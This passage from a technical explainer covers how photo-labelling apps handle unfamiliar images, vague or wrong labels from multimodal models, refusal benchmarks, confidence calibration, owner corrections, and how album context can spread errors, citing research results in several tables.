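Jiang and colleagues compared this with a method that uses only the softmax confidence over ImageNet's 1,000 class names. The threshold let 95% of familiar photos pass, and the table shows how many unfamiliar photos also passed.

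| Unfamiliar photos | Confidence among real labels | NegLabel |
|---|---|---|
| Species (iNaturalist) | 32.2% | 1.9% |
| Scenes (SUN) | 38.8% | 20.5% |
| Scenes (Places) | 46.2% | 35.6% |
| Textures | 58.5% | 43.6% |

The check takes about a millisecond per photo, and choosing the words takes a few minutes on one graphics card. Bitterwolf and colleagues found ImageNet objects in more than half the Places pictures they checked, so some of the results counted as failures on Places may be correct.

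A simple model explains why using many words helps. If each word has a 1% chance of matching a familiar photo and a 1.5% chance of matching an unfamiliar one, the expected numbers of matches with 100 words are 1 and 1.5, a difference that random variation easily hides. With 10,000 words, they are 100 and 150, with typical variations of only about 10 and 12. The model assumes that matches are independent, but a photo that matches "kettle" will often also match "teapot". Past some point, the extra words also resemble the real labels more closely. Averaged over the four collections, the share of unfamiliar photos that passed was 36.1% with 1,000 words, 25.4% with 10,000 and 31.7% with 50,000.

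NegLabel's selection rule is likely to discard a word such as "ferret" because it is similar to "cat" and "rabbit", even though a ferret owner needs that word. In a harder test, with 100 ImageNet categories as the real labels and ten others as the unknown ones, 40.2% of the unfamiliar photos still passed, down from 60.0%. The method also can't correct a dog labelled "cat", because it adds the shares of all the real labels together. *NegAS* (2026), a later method for locating objects in pictures, uses a language model to propose the competing words but also keeps those least similar to the real labels.

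### Labels that a model writes itself

A multimodal language model has no fixed label set, so it can write "ferret" even if nobody put the word on a list. This removes the forced choice that softmax imposes, but the model can still write the wrong word. For search, a vague answer is better than a wrong one, because a search for "dog" finds a photo of a Samoyed labeled "dog" but misses one labeled "Arctic fox".

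Conti, Mancini and colleagues (2025), in *On Large Multimodal Models as Open-World Image Classifiers*, asked 13 models what type of object was in each picture in ten collections. They scored the answers in several ways, including whether the exact name appeared and whether a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, accepted the answer. On pictures of particular car and aircraft models, Llama accepted 76.7% of the answers from LLaVA-OneVision 7B, but 0.0% contained the exact name. On flowers, food and pets, Llama accepted 64.0% of the answers from Qwen2-VL 7B, the highest share for any of the 13 models. Overall, the models did worse than CLIP and SigLIP, which had the advantage of choosing from a fixed list that contained the right name.

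In *Specificity-aware reinforcement learning for fine-grained open-world classification*, Angheben, Berasi and colleagues (2026) used a larger language model, Llama 3 72B, to compare each answer with the correct name and separate vague answers from wrong ones. The table shows the results for flowers, food and pets.

| Model | Exact, or more specific | Right but broader | No answer | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
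| InternVL2.5-8B | 17.4% | 33.9% | 20.7% | 27.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 39.5% | 43.7% | 1.4% | 15.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, told to be specific | 51.2% | 28.6% | 3.4% | 16.8% |
| SpeciaRL-7B | 69.0% | 15.8% | 0.0% | 15.2% |

Qwen2.5-VL gave vague answers more often than wrong ones. When told to be specific, it gave many more exact names and slightly more wrong answers. On cars and aircraft, the share of wrong answers rose from 8.1% to 11.0%.

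Angheben and colleagues trained SpeciaRL, a version of Qwen2.5-VL, by having it answer each question ten times and rewarding an answer only if it was at least as specific as the best correct one of the ten. If its best correct answer was "dog", "dog" earned the reward, so the training did not push it to guess a breed. On flowers, food and pets, this gave far more exact names with no increase in errors. On cars and aircraft, wrong answers rose to 14.5%. The trained model also stopped declining to answer, which is a disadvantage in a photo app where no label is better than a wrong one.

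### When no offered answer is right

Some apps will still need a fixed list, perhaps because their search index uses one. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) gave four multimodal models all 1,000 ImageNet names and told them to choose one for each picture. Human annotators had already rechecked 31,250 of the pictures and found that 1,345 had no correct label on the list. The table shows how often each model wrote an answer that wasn't on the list.

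| Model | One clearly correct label | No correct label |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4o | 3.4% | 16.4% |
| Qwen3-VL | 8.7% | 24.2% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 23.6% | 42.5% |

All four models gave answers from outside the list more often when the list didn't include the right one, so the pictures had some influence. But GPT-4o still chose one of the wrong names 84% of the time, and InternVL3.5 almost always did. The models had been told to choose from the list, so these figures partly measure instruction-following, and a model allowed to answer "none" might do better. An answer from outside the list could also be wrong.

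The accuracy figures in the same study don't show this problem, because Kisel and colleagues counted every answer as correct when a picture had no valid label. GPT-4o reached 82.4%, behind the best conventional classifier at 90.0%. Letting the models answer freely and then converting their words to the nearest ImageNet name helped Qwen3-VL but not GPT-4o. The conversion can bring back the forced choice, since a photo that a model calls "ferret" still ends up under "cat" if that is the app's nearest tag. When Qwen3-VL gave a name that wasn't on the list, the conversion found a correct one only 38.75% of the time.

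Several benchmarks directly test whether a model can decline to answer. *CLIP-UP* (2025) describes multiple-choice questions in which every option is wrong, and cites earlier attempts to help models by adding "None of the above" as an option. A model that always declined would get all of these questions right, so the benchmark used in *Dr. No* (2026) pairs each one with a question that has a correct option. The model gets full credit only if it answers the question that has a correct option and declines the other.

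In *VisionTrap* (2025), the open model LLaVA failed to decline 99% of the unanswerable multiple-choice questions, and mostly picked the first option. *OneScene-Bench* (2026) asked questions about pictures without supplying them. Qwen3-VL-32B, InternVL3.5-38B and LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B never said that they needed to see the image. Gemma 4 31B declined 293 of 300 questions about where things were, but only 21 of 700 that asked it to count. Refusal thus depends on the model and on how the developer words the question, so a developer would have to test refusal on labelling in particular.

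### Asking a model how sure it is

A multimodal model can write a confidence score next to its label, but it generates the score as text, and training may not have tied that text to accuracy. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) cites earlier findings that most of the scores language models write are between 80 and 100, and that calibration gets worse as pictures become more damaged. It also compares the written scores of two open models, each with about 2 billion parameters, with the probabilities the models gave to the words of their answers. These probabilities contained information about errors that the written scores left out.

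Developers can read these probabilities only if the model's maker provides them. The probabilities can also mislead, because a model may divide them between synonyms. If it gives "sofa" 50% and "couch" 45%, the answer "sofa" looks doubtful even though the two labels for that object total 95%.

*The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) tested whether a model's written confidence depends on the reasoning it writes before its answer. When parts of that reasoning changed, Qwen3-VL-8B's scores for how well it had seen the picture stayed nearly the same in about 64% to 73% of cases. After training meant to improve calibration, that share was 70% to 79%. Scores can therefore match accuracy on average without responding to the model's mistakes on a particular photo.

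The calibration training came from *VL-Calibration* (2026), in which the model gives separate confidence scores for what it sees and how it reasons. In a manual review of 1,000 of the paper's examples, confident errors came mainly from the model misreading details in the image or describing ones that were absent. Some came from relying on what is usually true instead of on the image. Better reasoning alone would not fix the invented brand names on the blurred product photos, because the model had already misread the package.

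### Corrections from the owner

The owner knows what the photos show, so a correction is the most reliable new information an app can get. The app can change the label on that one photo, and it can also look for photos with similar features and offer to relabel them. One photo marked "ferret" could help the app find dozens of others without retraining the network. Massiceti and colleagues found that five example pictures sometimes helped CLIP with unusual objects, which suggests that this can work.

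When an owner corrects a label to "ferret" and the app applies the correction to similar photos, it may also relabel photos of the family's cat if the network gives the two animals nearly the same features. Asking the owner to confirm the group first would catch this. Owners correct only the errors they see, so photos missing from a search usually stay missing.

### How an album can spread one error

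An app can use dates, places and neighbouring photos to estimate what a picture is likely to show. Warden describes the usual method, which is to estimate how often each category occurs where people will use the classifier and adjust the scores to match. Suppose a network trained on equal numbers of sheep and dogs gives the dog in a field 88% for "sheep" and 12% for "dog". The app multiplies each score by how common that animal is, then rescales the results to sum to 100%.

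| What the app assumes | "Dog" | "Sheep" |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs and sheep are equally common | 12% | 88% |
| At home, 40 dog photos for every sheep photo | 85% | 15% |
| On a farm visit, five sheep photos for every dog photo | 3% | 97% |

When the app mistakes the family dog for a sheep, information about the household's habits can correct the label. If the family takes the dog to a farm, however, the location data leads the app to give the wrong label a higher confidence score than before. Applying the household's usual proportions of dog and sheep photos everywhere would cause the opposite mistake, because a real sheep with the same scores would be labelled a dog. The extra information changes which photos the app gets wrong, and it helps overall only if its assumptions suit most of the album.

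An app that combines predictions from neighbouring photos can become overconfident by counting the same evidence more than once. Suppose the odds for "cat" over "dog" are 3 to 1 in each of five frames taken within a second. If the app treats the frames as independent evidence, it multiplies the odds to get 243 to 1, and its confidence rises from 75% to 99.6%. But the frames are nearly identical, so a shadow that misled the classifier in the first probably misled it in all five. If the app instead copies the most confident label to the whole burst, a single error made with 98% confidence puts the wrong label on all five photos.

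The errors can then reinforce themselves. An app that learns the household's habits from its own labels will treat the mislabelled dog as evidence that the family photographs sheep, and become more likely to choose "sheep" next time. *Large Multimodal Models as General In-Context Classifiers* (2026) reports a related problem in multimodal models, which performed poorly when the example pictures they received as context were imperfect. Its remedy is to give the examples provisional labels and repeatedly revise each label based on the others. That can correct an isolated mistake, but it works less well when most of the neighbouring examples share the same error.

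An app can limit the spread of a wrong label by storing the label it got from the image separately from any change it made because of the album, and by learning the household's habits only from labels the owner has confirmed. When the owner corrects a wrong label, the app can undo every other label that depended on it.
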